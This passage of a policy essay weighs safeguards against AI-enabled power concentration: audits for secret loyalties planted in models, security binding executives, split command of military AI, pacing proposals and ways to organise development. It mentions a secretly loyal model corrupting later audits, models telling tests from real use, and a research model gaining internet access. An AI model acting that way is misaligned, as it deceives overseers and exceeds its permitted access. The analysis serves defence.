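The Paris Call, which France hosted on 9 November, is more detailed. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies among the signatories. The governments include France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and the companies include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The United States, China and Google are not on the list.

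Developers that signed the Paris Call promised to keep the ability to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them room to refuse. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and, with the developers, a common framework for evaluating models. The French safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

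The declaration focuses on misuse and loss of control. Its shutdown promise would help if a model stopped obeying its developer, but not if the developer misused it. The whistleblower channels are more relevant to power concentration, as long as governments accept reports about executives' conduct as well as technical faults.

Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day, he asked the Security Council for common ways to evaluate and verify those risks, and said that "Power on this scale cannot go unaccountable" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). His appeal is the only one of the initiatives that aims at worldwide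 verification, but it is only an appeal, and the United States and China can both veto Security Council resolutions.

International verification is therefore still at the stage of agreeing to talk. A realistic next step, which Barnett recommends, would be for the two countries to tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal models have become. Each could check the other's stated locations against satellite images and electricity use before either had to admit inspectors.

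### While AI automates AI research

Automating AI research shortens the time a threshold stays effective. If AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, a 1,000-fold margin lasts only 3.1 years at Barnett's slow rate and ten months at the fast one, half as long as it would otherwise. Interviews with researchers and limits on what they may study also become less useful as AI systems do more of the research.

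The most important safeguards at this stage are inside the developer, because this is when an executive could first build a secret loyalty into an AI without human help. Forethought wants its safeguards in place by the time AI can meaningfully assist a coup. Safeguards against secret loyalties need to exist earlier, before AI can do most of a company's research. If the first secretly loyal generation goes undetected, it may help with every later audit.

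**Rules for legitimate use.** Forethought wants documents like Anthropic's constitution to require AI systems to obey the law and to forbid them from helping anyone get around the developer's security or insert secret loyalties. The rule against secret loyalties needs to be explicit because creating one may not be illegal.

A refusal rule can obstruct honest work. Researchers who study how to detect secret loyalties have to build models that have them, and an AI system cannot easily distinguish these researchers from plotters. Forethought suggests that the system could help but log the request, so that reviewers could later compare it with the person's official duties, or it could wait until several people had approved. Projects that use a lot of computation should need more approvals, because they are more likely to produce a loyalty that nobody else can detect.

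**Audits.** Auditors should receive the model's weights and training data, as in the experiments on hidden aims. Forethought proposes also giving them the training code, the history of changes to it, and logs from the AI systems that helped write it. A plotter can remove evidence from a finished model more easily than from every record of how the company made it. If a company refuses outsiders this much access, its own staff could do the deeper audit and outsiders a more limited one, but the staff would answer to the executives under suspicion.

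**Security that binds executives.** Most computer security protects a company from outsiders and junior employees. Forethought wants protection against the chief executive as well, and suggests several ways to provide it:

- Different teams control different stages of training, even after AI could do all of it.
- Several people review all the code used to develop a model.
- Anyone who uses a model without the normal safeguards must do so through a system that records it, or with other people's permission. Better still, the company avoids making such models.
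- The company computes a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and stores it in several places. If someone later alters the weights, the fingerprint no longer matches.

A fingerprint reveals tampering after training but not a loyalty inserted during training, so the company also needs the divided teams and code reviews. Independent testers should then try to defeat the whole system by inserting a secret loyalty themselves.

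Forethought also recommends that no team or small group of executives have much better research AI, or much more computing power to run it, than everyone else. Employees and auditors need comparable tools to notice what the executives are doing. This conflicts with secrecy, because each additional person with access could leak the model or sell it to a foreign government.

All these measures slow research down, and companies in a race will be tempted to drop them. A safeguard that takes 1 per cent of researchers' time is more likely to be kept than one that takes 20 per cent. Developers therefore have good reason to test the measures now, while delays do less harm. A chief executive who is not planning a coup also has a reason to accept them, because they protect the company from a successor who might attempt one.

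**Antitrust.** The American case against Google's search monopoly shows how long competition law can take to act. The Justice Department sued in October 2020, and a federal judge decided on remedies in September 2025. The judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He also banned exclusive distribution deals, including for Google's AI assistant, Gemini.

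The ban on Google's exclusive deals could help keep the AI market open, because it stops the company from using its power in search to take over a newer market. But the case against Google lasted almost five years. If progress were twice as fast as it is today, a company could make almost ten years' worth of progress at today's pace during a case that long. Antitrust is most useful before AI automates research, when authorities can block mergers and exclusive contracts for chips or cloud computing. Breakups take too long to stop a company that is pulling ahead within months.

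**Liability.** Companies that must pay for the harm they cause have a reason to prevent it. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove that an AI system had harmed them. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A separate EU directive on defective products applies to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates people for losses such as injury and damaged property, not for a loss of political power.

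Liability is also a weak deterrent against very large harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion causes $10 trillion of damage, and victims have an even chance of winning in court. The developer can expect to lose at most $250 billion, a fortieth of the damage. Someone who seizes the state can expect to lose even less, since they would control the courts. Liability could still encourage better security while courts are independent, particularly if insurers require audits before covering a developer.

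The Paris declaration recognises a need for clearer rules on who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. This is an intention to legislate and gives victims no new rights.

### After governments and armed forces rely on AI

Some safeguards have little effect until armies deploy AI, but they have to be designed in from the start. A general who already commands thousands of obedient machines has little reason to accept a redesign that would let them refuse orders. Procurement officials, legislators and contractors therefore need to settle the command structure before the first large deployments.

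Forethought proposes two ways to keep one person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup. An army could divide its autonomous weapons into small groups, each under a different junior officer, so that a general could command the weapons only through those officers. Or it could let the weapons act as one large force but require several people to approve their orders. Larger changes of strategy would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

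Requiring several people to approve an order protects the state only if they are independent. Suppose each of three approvers has a 20 per cent chance of going along with an unlawful order, regardless of what the others do. All three would then approve it only 0.8 per cent of the time. If a president has replaced them with loyalists who each agree 90 per cent of the time, all three would approve it 73 per cent of the time. A legislature that wants this safeguard to last should also control who appoints and dismisses the approvers.

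Splitting command can slow an army down, and commanders will object that waiting for several people to approve an order gives the enemy's machines time to strike. This objection is strongest for defence against an incoming attack, where seconds matter, and much weaker for sending autonomous weapons into the country's own capital. Forethought tentatively suggests a rule that would bar fully autonomous weapons from ever firing on the country's own citizens and leave domestic uprisings to human soldiers alone.

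**Refusing unlawful orders.** Forethought wants military AI to robustly refuse illegal orders, but someone has to decide how it should interpret unclear laws. If it follows the intentions of whoever wrote its instructions, those people gain enormous power. If it defers completely to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If it interprets the text itself, it may accept an order that exploits a loophole.

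Forethought does not solve this problem. It mainly recommends having many independent teams search for cases, however absurd, in which the rules would fail, and testing the systems on all of them before deployment. Reviewing logs afterwards works for a company's AI research assistant, because a plotter would usually need its help many times, but not for an army's AI systems, where one wrong response could be enough for the plot to succeed.

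Two simpler protections do not depend on the AI understanding the law. Human officers could hold a remote off-switch that works even if the AI's judgement fails. The army could also buy from several suppliers, so that no single supplier could take over most of its weapons. The suppliers would need to use different companies' AI to design and run the weapons, because a secret loyalty in a shared AI could spread to all the weapons.

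Governments should also supervise factories according to what they could produce. A plant that makes delivery robots may need few changes to make armed ones. A rule that covered only weapons factories would miss a company that built up a large industrial base and turned it to military use at the last moment.

**Procurement terms.** A government can require many of these protections by contract before it passes any law. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Forethought recommends this kind of diversity, but it protects the army only if the army could manage after losing any one of the four.

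Contracts between an AI supplier and a government can restrict both sides. The supplier can forbid the government to use a model against political opponents, and the government can require audits and bar the supplier from keeping hidden control of the model. Both sides have the most bargaining power before the system enters daily use. Later, an army that has organised its logistics and planning around one model may have to accept the supplier's conditions, and a company that depends on military revenue may drop its limits on how the model is used.

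A leader can also use procurement to make AI more partisan. The same month, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met the administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Whatever the merits of those standards, the order shows that the executive can quickly change how suppliers build models for the government. A later president could use the same power to demand models that obey every order. Congress could reduce this danger by writing the most important procurement terms into law, such as a ban on government AI that serves a party or an individual.

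Other measures are much less effective by this stage. A government is unlikely to break up the company that runs its air defences, and citizens often cannot sue the state without its permission. New taxes and public stakes in AI companies become harder to win as voters lose their economic leverage. Chip tracking can still work, but only if an agency outside the ruler's control holds the records.

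### After one group dominates

Once no person or institution can check a group's power, the group can ignore court orders, dismiss auditors and retrain AI systems that refuse to obey. Safeguards that need no new decision are the most likely to survive for a while. Law-abiding AI systems might keep refusing illegal orders until the group replaced them, and an off-switch could still work if the group couldn't reach the people who held it. Each would delay the group, perhaps long enough for others to organise, but neither would last indefinitely.

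After a coup, foreign governments would be the main remaining check. Forethought thinks they might prevent the coup's leaders from making their rule permanent if those leaders controlled only one country. Leaders who controlled the whole world could use AI to preserve their rule and its goals far into the future. Other states' nuclear weapons might protect those states from conquest, but would do little to restore democracy in the country where the coup happened.

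Chips might give foreign governments some peaceful leverage over a group that seized the United States. The group would not automatically control production of the most advanced chips, which depends on Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories. Barnett wants few facilities so that inspectors can watch them, while Forethought wants the supply chain to run through several countries so that no single country controls AI. The current supply chain largely meets both aims. The leverage would fade as the group built its own factories, and it would do little about the chips the group already had.

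Beyond that, the options are desperate. Barnett cites a RAND study of responses to an AI system escaping human control, such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics on the ground with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Similar attacks might weaken a regime that ruled through AI, but they would also cut off hospitals and water supplies, and the regime could shield its data centres in advance.

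## Whether to act early or wait for evidence

Most measures against power concentration work best before AI automates AI research, which is also when governments know least about what they need to prevent. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission in the early days of the car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust cars raised from untarred roads.

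A government that regulated cars as soon as they appeared would have passed strict laws about dust and missed the real harms. By the time those harms appeared, addressing them would have meant redesigning whole cities. Collingridge therefore favoured choices that are easy to reverse.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report recommends no policy, but it notes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so test results may become less reliable as the stakes rise.

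Waiting for conclusive evidence is especially risky with power concentration, because the only such evidence that AI lets a small group seize a powerful state would probably be a successful seizure. By contrast, researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model would help someone design a weapon.

### Four answers to the dilemma

Barnett argues for acting now to preserve options, without relying on a forecast. If nobody can see a point of no return in advance, a government that waits for a clearer signal is betting that the signal will come before that point. Suppose there is a hidden 15 per cent chance each year of passing it. After three years, the chance that the government can still act is 0.85³, or about 61 per cent, and the government cannot tell whether it is too late.

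Besides tracking chips, Barnett therefore wants governments to require developers to report their models' abilities, perhaps to resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. These measures would not halt AI development. But ignorance alone could justify almost any precaution, so the argument depends on the measures imposing little burden.

*AI timelines and points of no return* also points out that political will rises and falls. A country that cannot pass a law this year may manage it in five years, so it is unclear in what sense it has reached a point of no return. This objection is fair where the obstacle is public opinion or lobbying, but it is much weaker once a dangerous model has leaked, because the copies cannot be recalled even if political will returns.

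**Legislatures should pass rules now that take effect when AI reaches specified capabilities.** For example, a law could require a developer to give outside auditors its models' weights and training data once AI can do most of the developer's research. The law would cost companies little unless that happened. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance could support the same bill, since sceptics would not expect the requirement to take effect. Legislating is slow, and this way it would be finished before an emergency began.

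Someone still has to establish that the capability has appeared. Barnett notes that benchmarks often miss important abilities, which makes it hard to define clear red lines. The developer would do most of the testing of an internal model, and would have a reason to find that the model fell just short of the red line.

**One argument for waiting is that early rules often miss their target.** In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated home taping shortly before personal computers made most of it obsolete. They think the American government's decision to leave the early internet largely alone has aged better. Bad rules are also hard to remove once agencies and companies have organised around them. If compliance is expensive, the rules may protect the largest companies from competitors in the meantime.

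Early AI laws, for example, used training compute to identify dangerous models, but Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after the initial training. A rule that counted only the compute used in initial training would miss much of this progress.

Winter and Bullock would have governments hold back on restrictions but spend almost unlimited sums on expert staff, secure testing and flexible legal powers, because these take years to build. They would accept a 95 per cent chance that the money spent on any given measure is wasted. They reject the purer version of waiting that they associate with the libertarian writer Adam Thierer, in which government mostly enforces existing laws and encourages voluntary standards. They argue that nobody would leave the sale of nuclear weapons to the market.

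**Some proposals would ban superintelligence until it is safe and accountable.** *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out the agreement that Barnett's plan builds on. Barnett is a co-author, so the paper is not an independent endorsement of Barnett's proposals. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition until there is scientific agreement that the technology is safe and strong public support for lifting the ban.

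The best reason for a ban is that the other approaches assume somebody will be able to correct mistakes later. If nobody can check the people who control a superintelligence, the damage from one failed safeguard could be permanent. A ban also does not require predicting whether the abuser will be a president, an executive or a general.

A ban needs an authority that can inspect every large data centre. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that many kinds of international restraint would concentrate power and centralise AI development, and could give an advantage to authoritarian regimes. It still concludes that the world should gain the ability to slow down. The Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, argues in *AI: Why We Can’t Stop (but Must Steer)* that economic and military incentives make AI impossible to stop, but that states can steer it if they act early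 enough.

### What can be left to later AI advisers

Waiting might make sense if AI soon becomes far wiser than any human adviser, because laws drafted today could then look misguided. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, researchers at Forethought, agree that superintelligent AI could solve some problems for us, provided it is aligned. But they think people must deal with other problems beforehand, either because those problems will arrive before the AI can advise on them or because the opportunity to solve them will have passed by then.

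An AI-enabled coup could easily happen first, because plotters may get the AI they need before anyone has an adviser wise enough to design a better constitution.

Some opportunities disappear because institutions are slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly imagine the last century of change happening in a decade, while people still think and hold meetings at their usual speed. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. During the Covid pandemic, the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it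 has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Superintelligent advice would not shorten that notice period unless someone had already changed the rule.

Other opportunities depend on nobody knowing who will win. Philosophers call this a veil of ignorance, after John Rawls's idea that people would choose fair rules if they did not know their own place in society. Suppose three companies have equal chances of gaining total control of AI. An agreement to share control equally guarantees each company a third of it instead of a one-in-three chance of all of it, so a cautious company would accept. Once one company has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the same agreement would require it to give up more than half of what it expects to gain. Agreements to share power may therefore be the first to become impossible, well before superintelligence exists.

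It also matters who has access to the advice. A superintelligent adviser that answers only to a president will help the president. Citizens who have lost access to the best AI cannot count on it to tell them how to get their power back, so power concentration is one of the worst problems to leave for later. Choosing the rate for a tax on AI capital could wait much longer, as long as an elected legislature still has the power to set it.

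### Comparing the cost of acting with the cost of waiting

Let p be the chance of the harm, H its size, and ℓ the protection lost by waiting, meaning how much less likely a measure is to prevent the harm if the government adopts it later. Let C be the extra cost of acting now. Acting early pays if

p × H × ℓ > C.

The table applies this to the four positions. It sets the harm from extreme power concentration at one year of world output, $120 trillion, which many people would consider far too low. All the other numbers are invented to show how each position's conclusion could follow.

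| Position | p | ℓ | Benefit of acting early | Cost of acting early | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve options | 5% | 10 points | $600 billion | $100 billion | Act |
| Prepare rules with triggers | 5% | 8 points | $480 billion | $200 billion | Act |
| Wait | 1% | 2 points | $24 billion | $300 billion | Wait |
| Ban | 25% | 50 points | $15 trillion | $12 trillion | Act |

The ban is assumed to cost the world 1 per cent of its output for ten years. The triggered rules cost $50 billion to prepare, plus a 30 per cent chance of another $500 billion for compliance.

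Supporters of a ban mainly dispute the chance of the harm (p) and its size (H). If the chance were 1 per cent, the ban's benefit would fall to $600 billion, a twentieth of its cost. Barnett's case depends much less on agreement about the danger. Even at a 1 per cent chance of harm, a measure that costs $100 billion pays for itself if waiting would reduce protection by a little over 8 percentage points. Supporters of triggered rules mostly dispute the cost (C), since they think governments can postpone most of it until they know it is necessary.

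The strongest argument for waiting concerns ℓ, because a later rule may be better aimed. Suppose an early rule has a 40 per cent chance of targeting the right problem, and works half the time if it does. It then prevents the harm 20 per cent of the time. A later rule might have a 90 per cent chance of targeting the right problem but work only a fifth of the time because it comes so late. It would prevent the harm 18 per cent of the time, slightly less than the early rule. But if the early rule had only a 30 per cent chance of targeting the right problem, it would prevent the harm 15 per cent of the time, and waiting would give more protection.

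A measure can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. If a national system for controlling chips raised the chance of extreme power concentration by one percentage point, perhaps because a president could abuse it, the expected damage would be $1.2 trillion, twice the table's estimate of the benefit of preserving options. Measures that mainly inform several independent institutions, such as reporting rules and whistleblower protection, carry much less of this risk than measures that give one office control over who may use AI. They are also easier to repeal, which is consistent with Collingridge's advice.

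### A simulation in which the window closes in 2027

A simulation submitted to LessWrong in 2026 estimates that policy can prevent power concentration only until around 2027. The forum automatically rejected the post under its rule against AI-written or AI-assisted work, and there is little reason to trust the date. The simulation is still useful because its assumptions are explicit.

It assumes that AI companies gain power as their technology improves and replaces workers. The public notices about a year and a half after unemployment becomes visible, and new policy follows two and a half years after that. Meanwhile, the companies' lobbying weakens whatever governments pass:

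effective response = strength of the policy × (1 − political capture).

If a law has 80 per cent of the strength it needs and lobbying removes 90 per cent of its effect, the effective response is 8 per cent of what is needed. In every reported scenario, the effective response is below that level when the companies reach 60 per cent of all power, the simulation's crisis point.

The crisis comes in 2031 under the simulation's preferred estimate of how fast AI replaces workers, in 2038 under estimates attributed to Amodei, and in 2041 under what is labelled the Davos consensus. Subtracting the combined four-year delay from 2031 gives 2027. The simulation uses interacting equations, so subtraction only approximates it, but the table shows roughly how much the date depends on the inputs.

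| Delay between public awareness and policy | Crisis in 2031 | Crisis in 2038 | Crisis in 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years, the simulation's assumption | 2027 | 2034 | 2037 |
| 4 years, as for the EU's data protection law | Mid-2025 | Mid-2032 | Mid-2035 |
| 6 years, as for America's Sherman Antitrust Act | Mid-2023 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2033 |

The simulation assumes a shorter delay than either of the two laws it cites as the basis for that delay. With either law's delay, the window in its main scenario would have closed before the simulation was run. The dates in the table span 14 years, far more than the three to five years of error the post allows for.

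Other assumptions are just as doubtful. The simulation treats the AI companies largely as a single bloc and leaves out energy shortages. It extrapolates political capture from a few years of rapid growth in lobbying, including a sevenfold rise at OpenAI in one year from a small base. By the post's own account, this is the least well-supported part of the model. In the simulation, mass unemployment drives the whole process, yet American unemployment was still below 5 per cent in 2026. The simulation therefore gives good reason to worry about delays that add up, but hardly any reason to single out 2027.

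### Proposals to slow down in 2026

Most of the year's proposals to slow AI development were about losing control of AI or misusing it. A slower pace would also give courts, legislators and rival companies longer to respond to someone gaining too much power.

On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to Willison (2026), including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their request is close to Barnett's position.

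Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why AI labs might want outside help to slow down. Every company could prefer that they all slow down rather than all race. But each also gains by racing while the others slow down, so none wants to slow down first. A government can change this by monitoring an agreement to slow down and punishing any company that breaks it.

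The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws put the responsibility on the companies instead. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they urged leading developers to agree immediately on a common framework for pacing. In December, Pachocki was still trying to persuade rivals to accept a limit.

**Amodei's plan.** In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay behind the September call for a slowdown, Amodei wrote that "progress will still seem fast". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside companies, that democratic governments and industry cooperate on the pace of AI, and that they coordinate with China while continuing export controls. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers' reactions were mixed. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House's September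 accord with AI companies encourages similar steps.

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how quickly companies could use new AI to build better AI, and control the pace of the most advanced development more generally. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

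Anthropic has adopted a small version of the speed limit itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The company says this period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026). Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

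In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares the industry to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The driver needs to stop, and he likens Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would total 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days for each would total 12 to 18 months. Both totals overstate the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait.

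The wait could be more valuable against secret loyalties than these totals suggest, because auditors could examine a new model before it helps to build its successor. Two weeks would give them very little time, but two or three months might be enough for a thorough investigation. However, Anthropic's rule covers only capabilities research, so it would not stop an executive from using a new model to plan a takeover on its first day.

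*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture".

**OpenAI's proposed limits.** On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI models, measured by perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. On 30 November, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much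 smarter than people AI can get*).

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had a perplexity of about 2.7 at the time of GPT-3.5 and about 2.1 when they began to solve open problems in mathematics. Companies would not cross the first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a specified milestone. This rule has a trigger, but companies would apply it to themselves, and neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks.

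Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that the companies' scores are not comparable, because each tests its models on its own private code. Perplexity also misses what models learn in later stages of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same perplexity, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. Kaplan warned that a cap would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful outputs, and that this might be more dangerous. These are serious problems with using perplexity as the measure, but not with the idea of a shared limit. A limit that outsiders could verify would also stop one company from pulling far ahead, but without verification, the company that cheated would gain the most.

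OpenAI has shown that a company can pause on its own for a short time. It paused for two weeks in the summer. It also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its November report *Managing frontier AI risk*. Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Both pauses followed problems at OpenAI itself and ended within weeks, so they are weak evidence that a company would stop for long while its rivals continued.

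Anthropic's record is a further reason for doubt. In 2023, it promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited that decision in a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", which The Next Web covered in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. A company may have good reasons to change a promise that its competitors never made, but this is also why a trigger needs the force of law. A company can drop a voluntary one when keeping it is about to become expensive.

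In early December, California legislators introduced SB 27, a bill that would create such a law. It has not yet passed. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from April 2027 the bill would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers could spend on advanced AI research. It would also make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. The cap could help keep access to AI broad, because a company that could not use all its chips for research would have more reason to serve customers with the rest.

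### The opening after the November elections

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*). *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but noted that bills would still need President Trump's signature. Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

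This is an unusually good time to legislate. The new Congress sits until January 2029, and leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to fully automate AI research by 2028. If they are right, this may be the last Congress that can pass safeguards before that happens. A legislature whose majority opposes the president also has an obvious motive to limit what a president can do with AI, a motive the president's own party often lacks.

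Congress can use some of its powers without the president's agreement. Committees can hold hearings and demand documents, including about who has access to the most capable internal models. Congress can also attach conditions to spending bills that a president would find hard to veto. The annual defence bill is a natural place for limits on the command of military AI. In December 2020, President Trump vetoed that year's bill over unrelated matters, and Congress overrode the veto within days.

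Partisanship could still waste the opportunity. If limits on presidential control of AI look like an attack on Trump, few Republicans will vote for them, and a later Republican majority might repeal them. Delaying the most contentious limits until January 2029 could help. Neither party knows who will be president then, so both would have a reason to want protection from the other. But the delay would leave two years without those limits, just when AI companies expect to automate their research.

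## Whether to spread advanced AI or put it under one authority

Laws that limit a president's control of AI do not settle who should control it. If many developers have advanced AI, each can expose or resist another that tries to seize power, but they also race one another, and regulators have more models to watch. A single project is easier to secure and slow down, but anyone who seizes it has no rival. A concentrated supply of chips involves the same trade-off, since whoever controls it can decide who gets AI.

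Suppose each developer has a 2 per cent chance of losing a dangerous model to thieves and a 5 per cent chance of having a leader who tries to seize power. An attempt succeeds only if every other developer fails to stop it. With n developers, each of which has a chance r of stopping the attempt, the chance of a successful seizure is roughly

(1 − 0.95ⁿ) × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹.

All these numbers are invented.

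| Developers | At least one loses a dangerous model | Successful seizure if rivals are close (r = 50%) | Successful seizure if rivals are far behind (r = 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.9% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.4% | 15% |
| 10 | 18% | 0.1% | 16% |

In the illustration, a second developer barely reduces the risk of a seizure of power, because it adds another possible usurper as well as another defender. Five closely matched developers carry less than a third of the risk that a single developer would, but if the rivals are far behind, having five triples the risk. Spreading AI therefore protects people mainly while developers stay close in ability, and an intelligence explosion could end that parity. The illustration leaves out governments and assumes that developers fail independently, but one government order could stop them all from resisting.

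### Five ways to organise AI development

**Several competing companies** could develop advanced AI, which is roughly the current arrangement. Customers and governments can leave a company they distrust, and rivals have both the expertise and the motive to find fault with its models. The main problem is that the companies race each other. Cotra points out that keeping them equally advanced conflicts with preventing an AI takeover, because a tighter race leaves less time for safety work. A government would also find it difficult to keep them equally advanced.

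**Open-weight release.** Nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded, so a government cannot easily cut off its critics' access. Users of closed models lack this protection. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers in India lost two models overnight in June 2026, when the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend them. The main drawback of open-weight release is that criminals can also download the models and remove their safeguards. Release also equalises power less than it seems to, because a citizen with one computer might run a single copy while a company with large data centres runs millions.

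**A single national project** could let the state end the race at home, guard the weights as it guards nuclear secrets, and put the technology under officials whom voters can remove. But it would also give a head of government the exclusive access that a coup requires, and nonplus already attributes more of the risk to heads of government than to company leaders. Forethought advises making any central project resistant to a coup. That would mean applying the safeguards it wants in companies, such as divided teams and independent audits, to the project's director and the president. Congress and the courts would also need their own access to the project's AI.

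A government can gain much of this control without owning anything. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thought partial or full nationalisation much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Linch expected the executive branch to influence what values the leading models follow and when companies release them.

If the leading countries built advanced AI together in an international project, none would have to fear that another would build it first, and no single leader could use it without the others' consent. The closest precedent is a 1946 United States proposal for an international authority to control dangerous nuclear activities, which the Soviet Union rejected. Even a successful project would have to put its data centres in some country, and that country's government could seize them.

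Amodei proposes a looser arrangement, a coalition of democracies that would share chips, deny them to adversaries and defend one another. Members would have to adopt safeguards against AI-powered repression. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs, so if a member's leader abused AI, the coalition could expel that country but not overrule its leader.

**Private development under public oversight.** Amodei compares this arrangement with the regulation of aircraft. Companies would build the models, independent testers would examine the most powerful ones, and the government could block any that posed unacceptable risks. This would divide power between the companies and the state. The main risk is that companies capture the regulator, or that a president uses it to punish critics.

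To limit political abuse, Amodei would let the government block models only over cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes these dangers worse. One drawback is that the government could not block a model solely because a chief executive had exclusive access to it.

| Arrangement | Against misuse by outsiders | Against a hostile government |
|---|---|---|
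| Several companies | Weak if racing weakens security | Fairly good if companies can refuse and customers can switch |
| Open-weight release | Very weak | Good for access, but the state can still own far more chips |
| National project | Strong if its security holds | Very weak |
| International project | Strong if its security holds | Good, except against the host |
| Public oversight | Fairly strong | Depends on independent regulators and courts |

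Private development under public oversight is the most promising of the five options for now. It does not require rival states to merge their projects, and it avoids giving the best AI to everyone or to one leader. However, the overseers must not all answer to the president.

### What company leaders want

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned in an August interview that a handful of companies or people might control AI and leave everyone else without a say. He also argued that fear of losing control of AI could lead to this by persuading people to trade liberty for safety. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, takes this as a thinly veiled reference to Amodei.

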